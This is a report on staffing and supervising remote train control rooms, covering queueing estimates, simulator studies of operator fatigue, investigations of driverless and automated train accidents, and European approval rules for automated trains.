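A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how few operators a railway might need. If 100 trains are running and each needs help once in 200 hours, the control room gets one call every two hours on average. If each problem takes 20 minutes, a single operator is busy about 17 percent of the time, so about 17 percent of new calls have to wait.

With two operators, a call waits only if both are busy. Let *a* be the number of calls per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes, here 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6. The standard queueing formula for the share of calls that wait is then

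*a*² / (2 + *a*) = 0.013

or 1.3 percent. The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and that their lengths vary widely around the average. On the same assumptions, a call that has to wait does so for 24 minutes on average with one operator and 11 minutes with two.

Replacing 100 people in cabs with two at desks would save a lot, but each operator would be idle 92 percent of the time, handling about two calls in an eight-hour shift, which would take about 40 minutes. If engineers made the trains ten times more reliable, each operator would get one call every five shifts.

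Fewer calls wait when the same number of operators share a larger area. If two control rooms each have 100 trains and one operator, 17 percent of calls wait. If the rooms merge, so that two operators share 200 trains, about 5 percent wait. But each operator then has to know twice as many routes.

### When twenty trains stop at once

The calculation doesn't hold when one cause stops many trains. If a storm stopped 20 of the 100, two operators would deal with them two at a time, and the last two trains would wait three hours. To start work on every train within 20 minutes, the railway would need ten operators, who would be idle for more than 98 percent of an ordinary day.

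An annual average would barely show this problem. If the trains ran around the clock and one such storm hit each year, the annual share of calls that wait would rise only from 1.3 to 1.7 percent. A railway should therefore plan its staffing for its worst plausible day.

If the mobile network fails, extra operators don't help, because none of them can connect to the trains. If the signalling fails, the video link still works, but each train may need someone to drive it. When that happened on the Docklands railway in March 2009, six trains kept running because each had an attendant who could drive, whereas two remote operators could have driven only two of them at a time.

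Radio calls would add to the operator's workload. *D12.1* from Europe's Rail requires a responsible remote operator to answer every emergency alert, but in a storm that operator may already be driving another train.

Thomas-Friedrich, Schöne and Mühl (2024), in *Tele-Tf: Ein neues Berufsbild entsteht*, list simultaneous calls as one of eight situations a remote operator's job has to cover. Someone must rank the calls and pass some to colleagues. For ordinary work, they suggest that operators finish with one train before taking the next, even if they have to wait for permission to move the first. Switching back and forth takes mental effort and makes it easier to confuse two trains. This rule is sensible for a door fault, but a train with smoke on board should be an exception.

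### Bored, out of touch and out of practice

People who watch a reliable system for a long time get tired and notice less. They also lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what the train is doing and what is around it. When a call comes, they have to rebuild it from nothing. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues expect long stretches with too little to do, broken by short periods of extreme workload.

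The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Lo, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) lists speed control, route knowledge and decision-making in critical situations as skills that drivers may lose when automation does most of the driving. It also describes the reverse problem, in which drivers trained for automatic trains get out of practice with the automation because few such trains are available and they mostly drive by hand.

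Operators get less practice as trains become more reliable. In the example, an operator who works 1,600 hours a year would handle about 400 calls, which is a fair amount of experience. If trains were ten times more reliable, the same operator would handle only 40 calls, totalling 13 hours of work, and perhaps two or three of them would involve failed level crossings. Training would have to provide the rest of the practice, as it should have for the emergency mode that Docklands attendants seldom use.

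### What the experiments measured

DLR has run several simulator studies on this question with professional staff. In the earliest described here, *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation*, Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017) had 26 drivers work for two hours, either by hand or with automation. Fatigue rose significantly over time, according to both the drivers' own ratings and physical measurements.

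In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues (2018) measured workload in separate tests of 13 signallers and 29 drivers. The signallers worked for about 15 minutes with automatic route setting and 15 without. All the drivers covered a rural section with older train protection and then a high-speed section with ETCS, where 15 used ATO and 14 drove by hand. They rated their workload on the scale ARTE used for its tablet, where 100 is ideal.

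| Task | Average workload |
|---|---|
| Signallers setting routes by hand | 103 |
| Signallers watching automatic route setting | 82 |
| Drivers driving by hand with older train protection | 96 |
| Drivers driving by hand with ETCS | 75 |
| Drivers watching ATO with ETCS | 66 |

Automation left both groups with too little to do, especially the drivers. But the drivers' workload fell most with ETCS, which shows them their speed limits and movement authority on a screen in the cab. The further drop with ATO was not statistically significant. The ETCS section was also a different kind of line and always came last, so the route and the time already spent driving may explain part of the change.

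Most of the remaining mental effort went into taking in information, and less into remembering and deciding. This is a poor use of people, because watching is what they do worst over long periods.

These two studies concern people who watch continuously. A remote operator who steps in only when a train sends an alert has a different job. Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019) compared the two jobs in *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, dividing 32 professional drivers into groups working at different grades of automation. The drivers rated their sleepiness before and after a simulated two-hour working period. Drivers who supervised automatic driving, at an intermediate grade, became more tired than those at a high grade, who monitored trains from a control centre and drove them by hand during disruptions. The control-centre group also reported a higher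 workload.

Brandenburger (2021), in *Remote Control of Automation*, draws on several such experiments to argue that the harm comes from monotony, so more automation can help if it leaves people with a more varied job. The argument is convincing for fatigue. The thesis also reports benefits for performance, but the argument is weaker there because the GoA3 measure is missing, as Brandenburger acknowledged in the paper for ERA.

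The two-hour test may also have been much busier than the real job would be. At the call rate in the example, an operator would have no calls in about six in ten two-hour periods. The higher workload suggests that the drivers in the control centre had plenty to do. The study therefore supports a job with regular interventions, but provides little evidence about one where calls come twice a shift or once a week.

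Other research is less encouraging. *Transition to Remote Train Control* (Morin, Olsson and Lau, 2026) cites a French study which found that remote control made train driving more monotonous and harmed drivers' attention, as well as evidence that it increases mental workload for several of the people involved. Both findings can be true if the work is tiring to follow on a screen but offers little variety.

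In a simulation, a train operator in the Netherlands found limits to how well drivers keep track of what is happening while ATO drives. Lo and colleagues say this risk may lead railways to restrict ATO to set periods, though they want more research on which parts of a journey this would apply to. They mention that drivers may need extra support against boredom after ten minutes of continuous automatic driving. This applies to drivers in the cab at GoA2, but someone supervising a single automatic train by video would have much the same task.

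Automation can also create work for others in the control room. Lo and colleagues describe a simulation of the line between Hoofddorp and Weesp with a driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller. At GoA2, the controllers' workload rose because the information from the ATO did not match their existing software and procedures. A railway that counts only remote operators may therefore underestimate its staffing needs.

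### Giving operators other work

The most common proposal is to stop asking people to watch trains constantly. In *Der Train Operator*, Brandenburger, Naumann and colleagues (2017) argue that whoever carries out an action should be responsible for it. If the automation controls the speed, a person should not have to keep checking it, and should take over only when the automation can no longer guarantee safety.

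A joint project by DLR and students at the Erfurt University of Applied Sciences compared the operators' job to working at a fire station, because operators do other useful work until an alarm sounds. The students presented their ideas to six railway experts, who thought the operators should work for the train company, not the infrastructure manager.

Some of this other work could be remote driving. *D5.4* (Europe's Rail, 2025) describes a remote driver who takes over when automation fails, and who also brings trains from the depot to the station and moves them around the yard. Preparing trains and putting them away would fit the same job. These tasks keep operators in practice, and the railway needs someone to do them anyway.

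Depot driving also makes operators less available. Suppose the two operators in the example each spend half their time on 12-minute depot movements and always finish a movement before answering a call. Both would be driving for a quarter of the time, so about a quarter of calls would have to wait, compared with 1.3 percent before. But those calls would wait only about four minutes on average, and the railway would get eight hours of depot driving from each shift. That seems worthwhile for most faults, as long as operators can stop a depot train and leave it when something urgent happens.

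Other suggestions include planning work, helping with maintenance problems and checking trackside vegetation on video. Checking vegetation would do little to relieve monotony because it involves more watching. Practice on a simulator would maintain skills directly. The sessions would have to be short and easy to interrupt, and the screen would have to show clearly whether the operator was driving a simulated train or a real one.

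Naumann and Brandenburger (2021), in *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, add communication and monitoring local traffic to the operator's tasks. These tasks should help more than unrelated office work would, because operators would already know what is happening on the line when a call comes in from a train. In the workplace that Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe, remote operators share a room with dispatchers and traffic controllers, and a large wall projection shows everyone the same traffic.

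### What drivers and signallers prefer

DLR asked the people who might do the job. Quante, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Tf: Ein attraktives Berufsfeld*, report a workshop in which six drivers and four signallers went through 25 choices about the job, from the type of speed control to the place of work. They preferred the following arrangement:

- Several operators share the trains in an area, and the system assigns each train that needs help.
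- The same person supervises and drives, but only when the system sends a warning.
- An operator handles one train at a time and takes over while it is standing still.
- Operators do other work while they wait.
- There are still staff on the train.

The last preference is awkward for a railway that hopes to run trains without staff on board. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues explain that with only basic equipment on the train, a remote operator can't do much after a collision or a technical fault unless someone on board can help. Better sensors and diagnosis would let the operator handle some of these cases alone.

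The drivers thought operators would need route knowledge, but the signallers disagreed. The Dutch drivers used remembered buildings to judge where to brake, which gives some support to the view that operators would need it.

Quante and colleagues then asked 64 drivers and 34 signallers to rate a written description of a day in the job. Respondents rated unpredictable tasks and interruptions to other work, which are hard to avoid for someone on call, among the least attractive features. The side tasks they liked best were helping colleagues, training others, improving their own skills and driving trains in normal service. They least wanted to provide customer information.

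Quante and colleagues suggest reserving fixed periods for side tasks to make the day more predictable. Drivers could also spend only part of their working time at the desk and the rest in a cab, which would help preserve their skills. But the participants rated a description of the work without working a shift, and a task that people like will not necessarily keep them alert or let them switch quickly to a stopped train.

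### One desk or two in ATO-Cargo

ATO-Cargo, the German freight project, is developing two control-room designs. In one, each desk can be used for both supervising and driving, and its screens change with the task. In the other, the supervisor and the remote driver work at separate desks.

The project works through incidents such as an overheated axle bearing. Today a trackside detector alerts the signaller, who stops the train and tells the driver to inspect it. Without a driver, one possible sequence is:

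1. The signaller stops the train directly through the train control system.
2. The remote operator learns of the stop from the signaller and from the train's sensors.
3. The operator studies the available data and decides whether the train can safely reach a nearby inspection track.
4. If it can, the operator agrees the movement with the signaller and drives the train there.
5. The operator examines it more closely by remote means. If doubts remain, a technician inspects and repairs it on site.

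This takes far more judgement than moving a lever, and it could easily last longer than the 20 minutes in the example. If the average call took an hour, two operators with the same 100 trains would keep 10 percent of callers waiting, rather than 1.3 percent.

Separate desks make the control room less flexible. If it has two people and only one of them drives, about 17 percent of calls wait for the driver, as they would with a single operator. This is less of a problem in a large control room with several drivers, though a driver still starts out knowing less than the supervisor. The combined desk looks better for a small control room, and workshop participants preferred it.

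In two online studies, drivers, system developers and human-factors specialists used clickable mock-ups of the separate desks to deal with incidents and hand over trains. They recommended changes to the order of actions, the lines of communication and the way the screens group and prioritise information. The mock-ups can show whether a screen is confusing, but not how well someone performs after five quiet hours. In late 2024 the project was still preparing a field trial of the desks.

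The proposed remedies have therefore reached different stages.

| Proposal | What users have done | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene only when a train calls | Worked for two hours in a simulator | Full shifts with very few calls |
| Add side tasks | Rated how attractive they are | Effect on alertness and response time |
| Combine supervision and driving at one desk | Chosen it in a workshop and rated a job description | Staffing levels and simultaneous calls |
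| Separate supervision from driving | Tried clickable mock-ups | Performance in daily service |
| Limit shift length or area size | Nothing yet | Which limits work |

Quante and colleagues recommend simulating the job to find the right area size, shift length and side tasks. Such a test should include whole shifts with only one or two calls, and others in which many trains stop at the same time. It should measure how quickly and correctly operators respond and how tired they feel.

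### Lessons from railways and roads

Existing driverless railways show that a control room can oversee a large fleet, but their operators have a narrower job. In Rio Tinto's control room, according to Morin and colleagues, a remote team monitors the trains' condition and deals with every notification. Response teams on the ground rescue trains that fail on the main line. In Nuremberg, the closed line keeps out many of the obstacles that would stop a train elsewhere, and service staff dealt with stuck doors in the early months. Either railway's ratio of trains to controllers would be too optimistic for an open line where the same few people also had to rescue trains by video.

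IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* gives a more cautious figure from road research, reporting a study in which one person could supervise five vehicles efficiently without being overwhelmed. Clear, timely information helped the supervisors decide, but too many messages distracted them. A train operator should be able to supervise more than five, because trains meet other traffic far less often than cars do and have a signalling system to keep them apart. Even at five trains each, 100 trains would need only 20 operators instead of 100 drivers, which is enough to give every train in the storm its own operator.

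## What accidents show about where control failed

The evidence on control rooms so far comes mainly from simulators, workshops and calculations. After a serious accident, investigators reconstruct, sometimes to the second, what controllers and attendants knew and did while a real train was in danger, and what the automatic systems detected and how they responded.

Three accidents have official reports detailed enough to follow each decision. Two happened on driverless passenger lines, in Taichung and Yokohama. The third involved an Australian ore train that ran away with nobody on board after its driver had climbed down to secure it.

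### Taichung: 43 seconds

The Green Line in Taichung, Taiwan, is a driverless metro with 16.7 kilometres of track, nearly all on a viaduct. Around midday on 10 May 2023, workers on the roof of a 31-storey building beside the line were using one crane to dismantle another. The arm of the first crane buckled, and the boom it was holding fell across the tracks just beyond Feng-le Park station. A two-car train with an attendant on board was stopping at the platform.

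Taiwan's Control Yuan, a state body that investigates public authorities, describes the sequence of events in its report, drawing on the work of the national transport safety board.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:27:03 | The boom lands on the track |
| 12:27:04 | Power alarms start to appear in the control room |
| 12:27:10 | The train doors open; the attendant steps out and looks towards the rear |
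| 12:27:13 | A security guard on the platform turns round after hearing the crash |
| 12:27:26 | The doors close |
| 12:27:29 | The train leaves |
| 12:27:31 | The guard raises a hand to tell the attendant to stop the train |
| 12:27:34 | The attendant calls the control room and takes out the key to the manual controls |
| 12:27:40 | A controller answers and asks the attendant to go ahead |
| 12:27:46 | The train hits the boom at 43.7 km/h |

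The boom went through the side of the train and killed a passenger. The crash also injured 14 other passengers and the attendant.

The automation was in control throughout and had no information about the boom. According to the operator, quoted by the Taipei Times (2023), the train's obstacle detector was a two-metre pole at the front that triggered the emergency brake only when it touched something. A viaduct keeps people and cars off the track, but objects can still fall onto the track from above.

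Several people knew about the danger before the train left or soon afterwards. The guard could only radio the station manager. The manager reported calling the control room at about the time the doors closed and getting no answer, but no such call is in the radio log. The attendant saw the guard's raised hand but did not understand it, went to the front of the train and saw smoke, then the boom. The emergency brake button was under a locked cover, and the passengers' stop button would have stopped the train only at the next station.

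In the control room, three of the six staff were at lunch, including the controller for the main line. The colleague covering for them had the depot and another station on the screen. The boom had cut the power on the neighbouring track, but the system restored it automatically within seven seconds. According to the Control Yuan's formal reprimand (2024) of the metro company, 302 power alarms appeared before the train came to rest, most of them silent. The shift leader saw that the track had power again, concluded that only the stations' electricity supply was affected, and had staff check the lifts and escalators.

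The times suggest that the attendant noticed the boom early enough for the train to stop before it. If the train accelerated steadily, it started about 100 metres from the boom and was doing about 13 km/h when the attendant called. With a one-second reaction time and the braking rate used for the Dutch train, it could then have stopped within 10 metres. When the controller answered six seconds later, it would have needed 36 metres and had 60 left. But the operator said that the control room takes 20 seconds to halt a train, and the train hit the boom 12 seconds after the attendant's call.

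Having a trained attendant on board did not prevent the crash, because the attendant could not reach the brake in time. A brake button without a locked cover would probably have prevented it. Emergency stop buttons on the platform might also have done so, according to the safety board's final report, as described in FTV News' *Transport board releases report on deadly Taichung MRT accident* (2024). The guard reached the end of the platform eight seconds before the train left.

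Since the accident, the company has treated power faults as a possible sign of an obstacle on the track. If the supply to either the track or the stations is abnormal, controllers hold every train at a platform and ask attendants and station managers to check the track. If both supplies are abnormal, they also cut power to the whole line. On the day of the accident, controllers following this procedure would have had 25 seconds to recognise the alarm and hold the train. Half the control room staff were at lunch, so an automatic hold would have been more dependable.

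The main causes lay outside the railway. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the safety board blamed how workers had operated the crane and the lack of clear rules restricting construction beside the line.

### Yokohama: a train that left backwards

On 1 June 2019, an automatic train with no staff on board left Shin-Sugita, a terminus of Yokohama's Seaside Line, in the wrong direction. It hit the buffer stop at the end of the track at about 25 km/h, injuring 17 of its 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) attributes the accident to a broken cable.

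Two cables told the motors which way to run. One was live for outbound trips and the other for inbound trips. The outbound cable had rubbed against a steel edge until its insulation wore through, and it broke during the train's previous outbound trip, within an hour of the accident. The motors kept the last direction in memory, so the train finished that trip normally and came back using the other cable. At Shin-Sugita it had to change direction again:

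1. The station's computer ordered the train to switch to outbound.
2. Equipment on the train selected the outbound driving desk and reported that the direction was set. It took this report from the circuit that selects the desk, not from the cable to the motors.
3. The station's computer found that the report matched its order, and told the train to leave.
4. The motors received power but no direction, and used the one in their memory, which was inbound.

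The train started at 20:14:57 and hit the buffer stop eight seconds later. It had about 24.5 metres of spare track, and the buffer was designed for impacts of up to 10 km/h. The protection system allowed speeds of up to 40 km/h at the time, and the train had no way to detect this kind of reverse running.

Two dispatchers were monitoring the trains but had no warning before departure. They first learned of the problem from a message that the emergency brake had come on. A passenger then told them over the intercom that the train had run backwards. To prevent the collision, a dispatcher would have had to be watching the right camera, notice the mistake and stop the train, all within eight seconds.

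A driver would probably have prevented the accident. At its average acceleration, the train would have been travelling at 9 km/h after three seconds, about 4 metres from its starting point. If a driver had braked then, at the Dutch braking rate, the train would have stopped after another 3 metres. An attendant among the passengers might not have reached the controls in time.

The Japan Transport Safety Board reasoned that a crew can make an emergency stop on a staffed train, so an unstaffed train has to detect the fault itself. It did not conclude that the line needed drivers. The motor controller with the memory function came from ordinary trains, which have drivers. The operator, the vehicle manufacturer and the equipment supplier had not agreed the specifications carefully enough, and it was unclear who was responsible for making the parts work together. Projects like EDITA could run into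 the same problem because they want to combine components from competing suppliers, and parts that each work as designed can still be dangerous together.

After the accident, the operator made these changes:

- The train now reports its direction from the same cables that control the motors.
- The motors run only if exactly one of the two direction cables is live.
- If the train moves while both cables are dead, the emergency brake comes on.
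- Staff checked the wiring on every train of this type and added protection where cables ran close to metal.

The operator also carried out a systematic hazard analysis of the automatic system and, according to the Board, found no safety problems beyond those the changes had dealt with.

### BHP: an hour on battery power

The mining company BHP runs ore trains with drivers on its railway in the Pilbara and directs them from Perth. On 5 November 2018, one of these trains ran away. It had four locomotives and 268 wagons, was almost 2.9 kilometres long and weighed about 42,500 tonnes. This account follows the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

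The train had two braking systems. The older one applies the brakes when air is let out of a pipe running along the train. BHP had added an electronic system that sends brake commands through a cable while the pipe stays full of air. At 3:38 a.m. a cable connector came apart, and the electronic system automatically stopped the train on a downhill slope.

The controller told the driver to secure the train with handbrakes, which meant walking along it in the dark and setting them wagon by wagon. Before leaving the cab, the driver should have moved the brake handle to a position that emptied the air pipe, but did not. BHP's procedure relied heavily on the driver's memory, and BHP had not clearly explained why this step mattered. The brakes on most of the wagons were now held on by battery-powered equipment, which was designed to shut down after 60 minutes and release them.

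At 4:38 the electronic system released the brakes, and the train began to roll. By then the driver had worked past about 110 wagons and was more than a kilometre from the cab. Automatic train protection (ATP) detected the movement and sent a braking request, but it went to the same electronic system. ATP could not empty the air pipe itself.

A team had arrived to help at 4:22 but went to an empty train on the next track and started putting on its handbrakes. BHP staff told the Bureau that the team would not have had time to secure the right train even if it had gone there.

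The controllers in Perth first set a signal ahead of the train to red, expecting ATP to stop it. When that failed, they expected it to stop on an uphill stretch near Woodstock. The train reached 162 km/h on track where the limit for loaded trains was 60 km/h. It slowed on the climb but was still travelling at about 128 km/h when it crossed a road. At 5:20 the controllers switched two sets of points to derail it. Six minutes later it left the track at 144 km/h, after running 91 kilometres. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 wagons and 2 kilometres of track, but injured nobody.

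The control room could not apply the brakes, but it made good use of the options it still had. It told the drivers of three other trains to stop, get out and move to safety, and it chose where the runaway would crash. However, it failed to warn the other railway companies whose tracks cross BHP's line on bridges, although a derailment underneath could have damaged the bridges.

BHP now requires drivers to complete a form after this kind of emergency stop and confirm each step with the controller before leaving the cab. The instructions explain why the air pipe must be empty. When a team comes to help, a supervisor must coordinate directly with the driver. BHP also introduced a more systematic check of how new equipment interacts with old. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau was satisfied that the company had reduced the risk from ATP's inability to stop a train whose electronic brakes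 had failed.

The accident also matters for driverless trains, because everyone designing them relies on ATP as the last safeguard. ATP can detect that a train is moving without permission and trigger the brakes, but it can't stop the train if the brakes don't work.

### Kuala Lumpur and Karratha

Much less detail is available on two other accidents. On 24 May 2021, two trains collided in a tunnel on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line. Train 40 had broken down and was empty except for a driver, who was driving it manually to a place where it could return to automatic operation. Malaysiakini's *MOT* reports the transport minister's account of the investigation. The driver and the controller missed critical procedures, and the driver took the train in the wrong direction. A manual hold was keeping Train 81 at the next station, but the hold ended too early, and Train 81 left with 213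 passengers and ran into Train 40.

The driver should have regularly reported track section numbers to the control centre but did not, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021). The controller therefore had no regular check on which way Train 40 was going. Early figures in the Phnom Penh Post's *Malaysia LRT crash* put the number of people seriously injured at 47 and lightly injured at 166, a total of 213, which equals the number of passengers on Train 81. The investigating committee made 23 recommendations for improving existing systems (Malay Mail, 2021).

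A collision on Rio Tinto's AutoHaul railway damaged 22 wagons and three locomotives about 80 kilometres from Karratha on 13 May 2024. The company said a driverless train had run into stationary loaded wagons and nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* (2024). Another early account described a recovery train hitting the driverless train it had come to collect. Rio Tinto said nobody was in the immediate vicinity, while the union said five people were working further down the line, according to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*.

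The national transport safety bureau did not investigate the collision, but the rail regulator did, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. The table omits the collision because, without official findings on which train moved and who controlled it, it cannot be used as evidence for or against any control arrangement.

| Accident | In control | What it lacked | Who could have intervened | Casualties | Main change |
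|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taichung, 2023 | Automation | Any sign of the boom before contact | Guard or attendant, with a brake button in reach | 1 dead, 15 injured | Hold trains at platforms after power faults |
| Yokohama, 2019 | Automation | The direction the motors would use | Nobody in time; a driver probably could have | 17 injured | Check direction at the motors; brake on uncommanded movement |
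| BHP, 2018 | Electronic brakes, then nothing | A lasting supply of power | Driver, before leaving the cab | None | Confirm each step with the controller |
| Kelana Jaya, 2021 | Driver on one train, automation on the other | Train 40's position and direction | Driver and controller | About 213 injured (early figure) | 23 recommendations |

### Do failures happen when control changes hands?

In two of the four cases, control was passing between automation and people. In Kuala Lumpur, the driver was returning a failed train to automatic operation. On the BHP train, the automatic system had stopped the train, and the driver had to make that stop permanent. The Docklands derailment of March 2009 also fits this pattern, since an attendant was driving by hand after the signalling had failed.

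Taichung fits this pattern only loosely, because control was never handed over there, although it should have been. The people who saw the danger tried to take control from the automation but had no quick way to do so. Removing every handover to avoid mistakes would make this kind of accident more likely.

In the Yokohama accident, the fault lay between two pieces of equipment. Nobody took over or gave up control between the order to depart and the collision, so more careful handovers between people and machines would not have helped.

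All four accidents do have something else in common. A person or system acted on a sign that things were in order, without checking the actual state of the train or the track:

- In Yokohama, the selected driving desk stood in for the direction of the motors.
- On the BHP railway, controllers assumed that an order to brake would produce braking.
- In Taichung, controllers took the return of power to mean that the track no longer needed attention.
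- In Kuala Lumpur, Train 81 left without reliable information about the train ahead.

This pattern is broad and would also fit many accidents with ordinary drivers, but it is useful because it leads to specific checks. Equipment can detect which way the wheels are turning, whether brake pressure has changed and whether a section of track is clear. In remote driving, ARTE's running clock also lets the operator check that a picture is current. Before a remote operator restarts a failed train, the desk should show what the brakes and wheels are doing, as well as which commands it has sent.

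The accidents also left very different amounts of time to respond. The Yokohama train hit the buffer stop after eight seconds, and the Taichung train hit the boom 17 seconds after leaving. A remote operator who first has to receive an alert and study a picture is unlikely to help in either case, but an automatic check or a person with a brake within reach might. The BHP controllers had an hour before the brakes released and 48 minutes afterwards. Better information and a direct way to apply the brakes would have made their control room far more effective.

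### Helping passengers from a distance

The rescue in Yokohama suggests what a control room can do once an unstaffed train has stopped. The dispatchers could see the platform, talk to passengers, stop every other train and arrange for an ambulance, but they could not treat anyone or lead passengers out.

Station staff boarded the train three minutes after the collision. It had run past its normal stopping point, so its doors no longer lined up properly with the platform gates. Staff found a door in the first car opposite the gate meant for the fourth, opened both and led passengers out. The ambulance crew arrived at 20:30, and all the injured were off the train by 20:56.

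The location helped a great deal, because Shin-Sugita was one of only three staffed stations on the line. If the train had stopped between two unstaffed stations, passengers would have had to wait for staff to reach them or leave on their own along a track with a live power supply. Even at Shin-Sugita, there were too few staff to record who had been hurt, and the company later introduced contact cards for injured passengers.

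Remote control can also make an accident worse when controllers can't see the damage. In 2021, an earthquake in Chiba derailed an automatically operated train. About ten minutes later, a dispatcher switched the power back on, intending to move the train to a station by remote control. Sparks flew and smoke came from under the floor. Someone beside the train would have been much more likely to notice that it had derailed.

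A long breakdown would test a control room in other ways, since passengers may become ill, hot or frightened even without a collision. The Yokohama rescue took about 40 minutes under favourable conditions. A railway planning to run without staff on board should therefore work out how long a team would need to reach the least accessible point on the line, not just the nearest station.

### Too few accidents for a comparison

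These accidents don't show whether driverless trains are safer than trains with drivers. They became well known because they were unusual or serious, and investigators don't publish reports on collisions that automation prevented.

Drivers also fail in ways that automation does not, and those failures have to be weighed against any argument for drivers based on Yokohama. In March 2024 another BHP train ran into the back of a stationary one in a yard at Port Hedland. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) describes a driver who had been sleeping badly and who moved the train forward, intending to stop behind the other one. The bureau found that the driver then acknowledged four prompts with no awareness or memory of doing so.

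Even a complete list of accidents would be weak evidence of the underlying accident rate if it contained only a few. If a group of metros had three serious accidents in ten years, the expected number per decade could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, at 95 percent confidence. Comparing accident records also requires the distance trains ran or the number of passengers they carried. UITP's line lengths show how far driverless metros have spread, but they measure neither.

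Metro operators could produce much better evidence by pooling their records. If metros with drivers had one serious accident in every 100 million train-kilometres, driverless metros would have to run about 300 million without a serious accident to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. On a 25-kilometre line with a train every three minutes each way for 18 hours a day, that would take about 46 years. Trains running at the same frequency on all 2,279 kilometres of GoA4 line that UITP counted would cover the distance in six months.

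Operators would have to agree on what counts as a serious accident and compare similar lines. Driverless metros are often newer and more likely to have platform doors, which prevent falls whether or not the train has a driver. The fairest comparison would be a metro with drivers, the same doors and equally modern signalling.

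## Who must approve the arrangement, and who answers for it?

Accident records are too sparse to show in advance that a new kind of train is safe. A railway therefore has to make the case that the train is safe before it carries anyone, and people outside the company have to examine that case.

### How Europe approves a change

On European main lines, most of the work falls on the company that wants the change. An EU regulation of 2013 on risk assessment requires it to judge whether the change is significant, considering how new and complex it is, how serious a failure could be and how easily the company could reverse it. Moving a driver's decisions to a computer or a distant desk would clearly count. The company then follows these steps:

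1. It describes the new system, including the points where it meets other companies' equipment and staff.
2. It lists the hazards in a record that it keeps up to date.
3. For each hazard, it shows that the risk is acceptable. It can follow a recognised standard, compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe, or estimate the risk directly.
4. An independent assessor examines this work and writes a report.
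5. The company declares in writing that it has the hazards under control.

The assessor does not take over responsibility for safety. Other bodies check the equipment and the company itself.

| Who | What they decide or check |
|---|---|
| Train operator or infrastructure manager | Whether it controls the risks in its own part of the railway |
| Independent assessor | Whether the risk assessment is sound |
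| Notified body | Whether the equipment meets the EU's technical specifications |
| National safety authority or ERA | Whether a vehicle may enter the market and whether an operator may run trains |

ERA handles vehicles and operators that cross borders. For those that stay in one country, the applicant can choose the national authority instead.

Remote driving involves at least two companies, because the operator runs the desk and the infrastructure manager's signallers must be able to contact it. The description in step 1 is meant to identify gaps between companies, such as the one that led to the Yokohama accident.

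These EU rules do not cover metros, which each country approves under its own law. An approval for a driverless metro therefore does not carry over to a main-line train, even if the two share equipment.

### Rules up to GoA2

The technical specifications let a train built to one set of rules run in several countries. The 2023 version covers automatic train operation (ATO) only up to GoA2. The Europe's Rail design for GoA3 and GoA4 has no legal force until the European Commission adopts it.

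A company can still seek approval for a GoA4 train without an adopted specification. But a notified body has no common text to check the perception system against, so the company has to justify that system case by case, and an authority in another country may want a different justification. DLR also sees regulatory hurdles to full automation on main lines, although GoA4 trains have run for years in closed systems.

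Remote driving has a similar gap. Funke and colleagues say its standardisation is still under way, and warn that solutions specific to one type of train raise costs and slow the introduction of remote driving. They want remote desks to use the standard ETCS driver's display and an existing ATO interface for traction and brakes, which would make an approval for one desk easier to reuse.

### Software that an assessor can check

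Europe's main standards for safety-critical railway software and signalling, EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, suit systems whose behaviour engineers can write down completely. For example, a metro's zone controller takes in train positions, routes and speeds, and engineers can state the correct output for every combination. Developers of the Météor metro in Paris, which opened in 1998, used a mathematical method to prove that safety software matched its specification.

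Nobody can write such a specification for what a person on the track looks like. Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte explain in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022) that the safety of a learned system also depends on whether its training data are complete and unbiased. Software can follow its specification perfectly and still fail to detect a child because the training pictures contained too few children.

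Systems that keep learning after approval are even harder to assess, because they no longer match the version the assessor examined. Peleska and colleagues think trains that negotiate their own way across a network are the least likely to be approved. In their design, the train's safety reactions, such as slowing for an obstacle, follow rules that do not change through learning.

### What the UL 4600 analysis found

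UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly for road vehicles. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe, with evidence for each step. Peleska and colleagues assessed on paper whether a GoA4 train on an open line could meet the standard's chapter on autonomous functions.

In their design, the interlocking still keeps trains apart. A central computer on the train provides automatic train protection (ATP) and chooses between four modes: normal running, slower running when something is uncertain, remote control, and manual driving by someone who comes to the train. Learned software is confined to perception, apart from possible uses in ATO, such as saving energy. The route to approval differs by function:

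| Function | Basis for approval |
|---|---|
| Enforcing speed and movement authority, and braking | Existing rail standards, at the highest of four safety integrity levels |
| Routine driving by ATO | Existing rail standards at a lower level, because ATP limits what ATO can do; UL 4600 for any learned parts |
| Detecting obstacles, reading signals, refining the train's position and watching passengers at the doors | UL 4600 for the learned parts |
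| Noticing faults on the train, as a driver does | Left out of the detailed analysis |

The last function is missing because nobody knows how to define "sufficient performance" for it. It relies heavily on the experience of drivers and other staff, whose effect on safety is hard to measure. This is a serious omission for an operator, because a GoA4 train has nobody on board to notice a strange noise.

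Each perception function has two channels that work in different ways, such as a neural network and conventional image recognition. A voting program compares their results and chooses the safer one. If one channel reads a signal as red and the other as green, the train treats it as red. If their results for an obstacle differ for too long, the program reports a failure and the train leaves normal operation.

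The argument depends on the two channels making mistakes independently. For example, one might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss an obstacle is the product of their individual chances.

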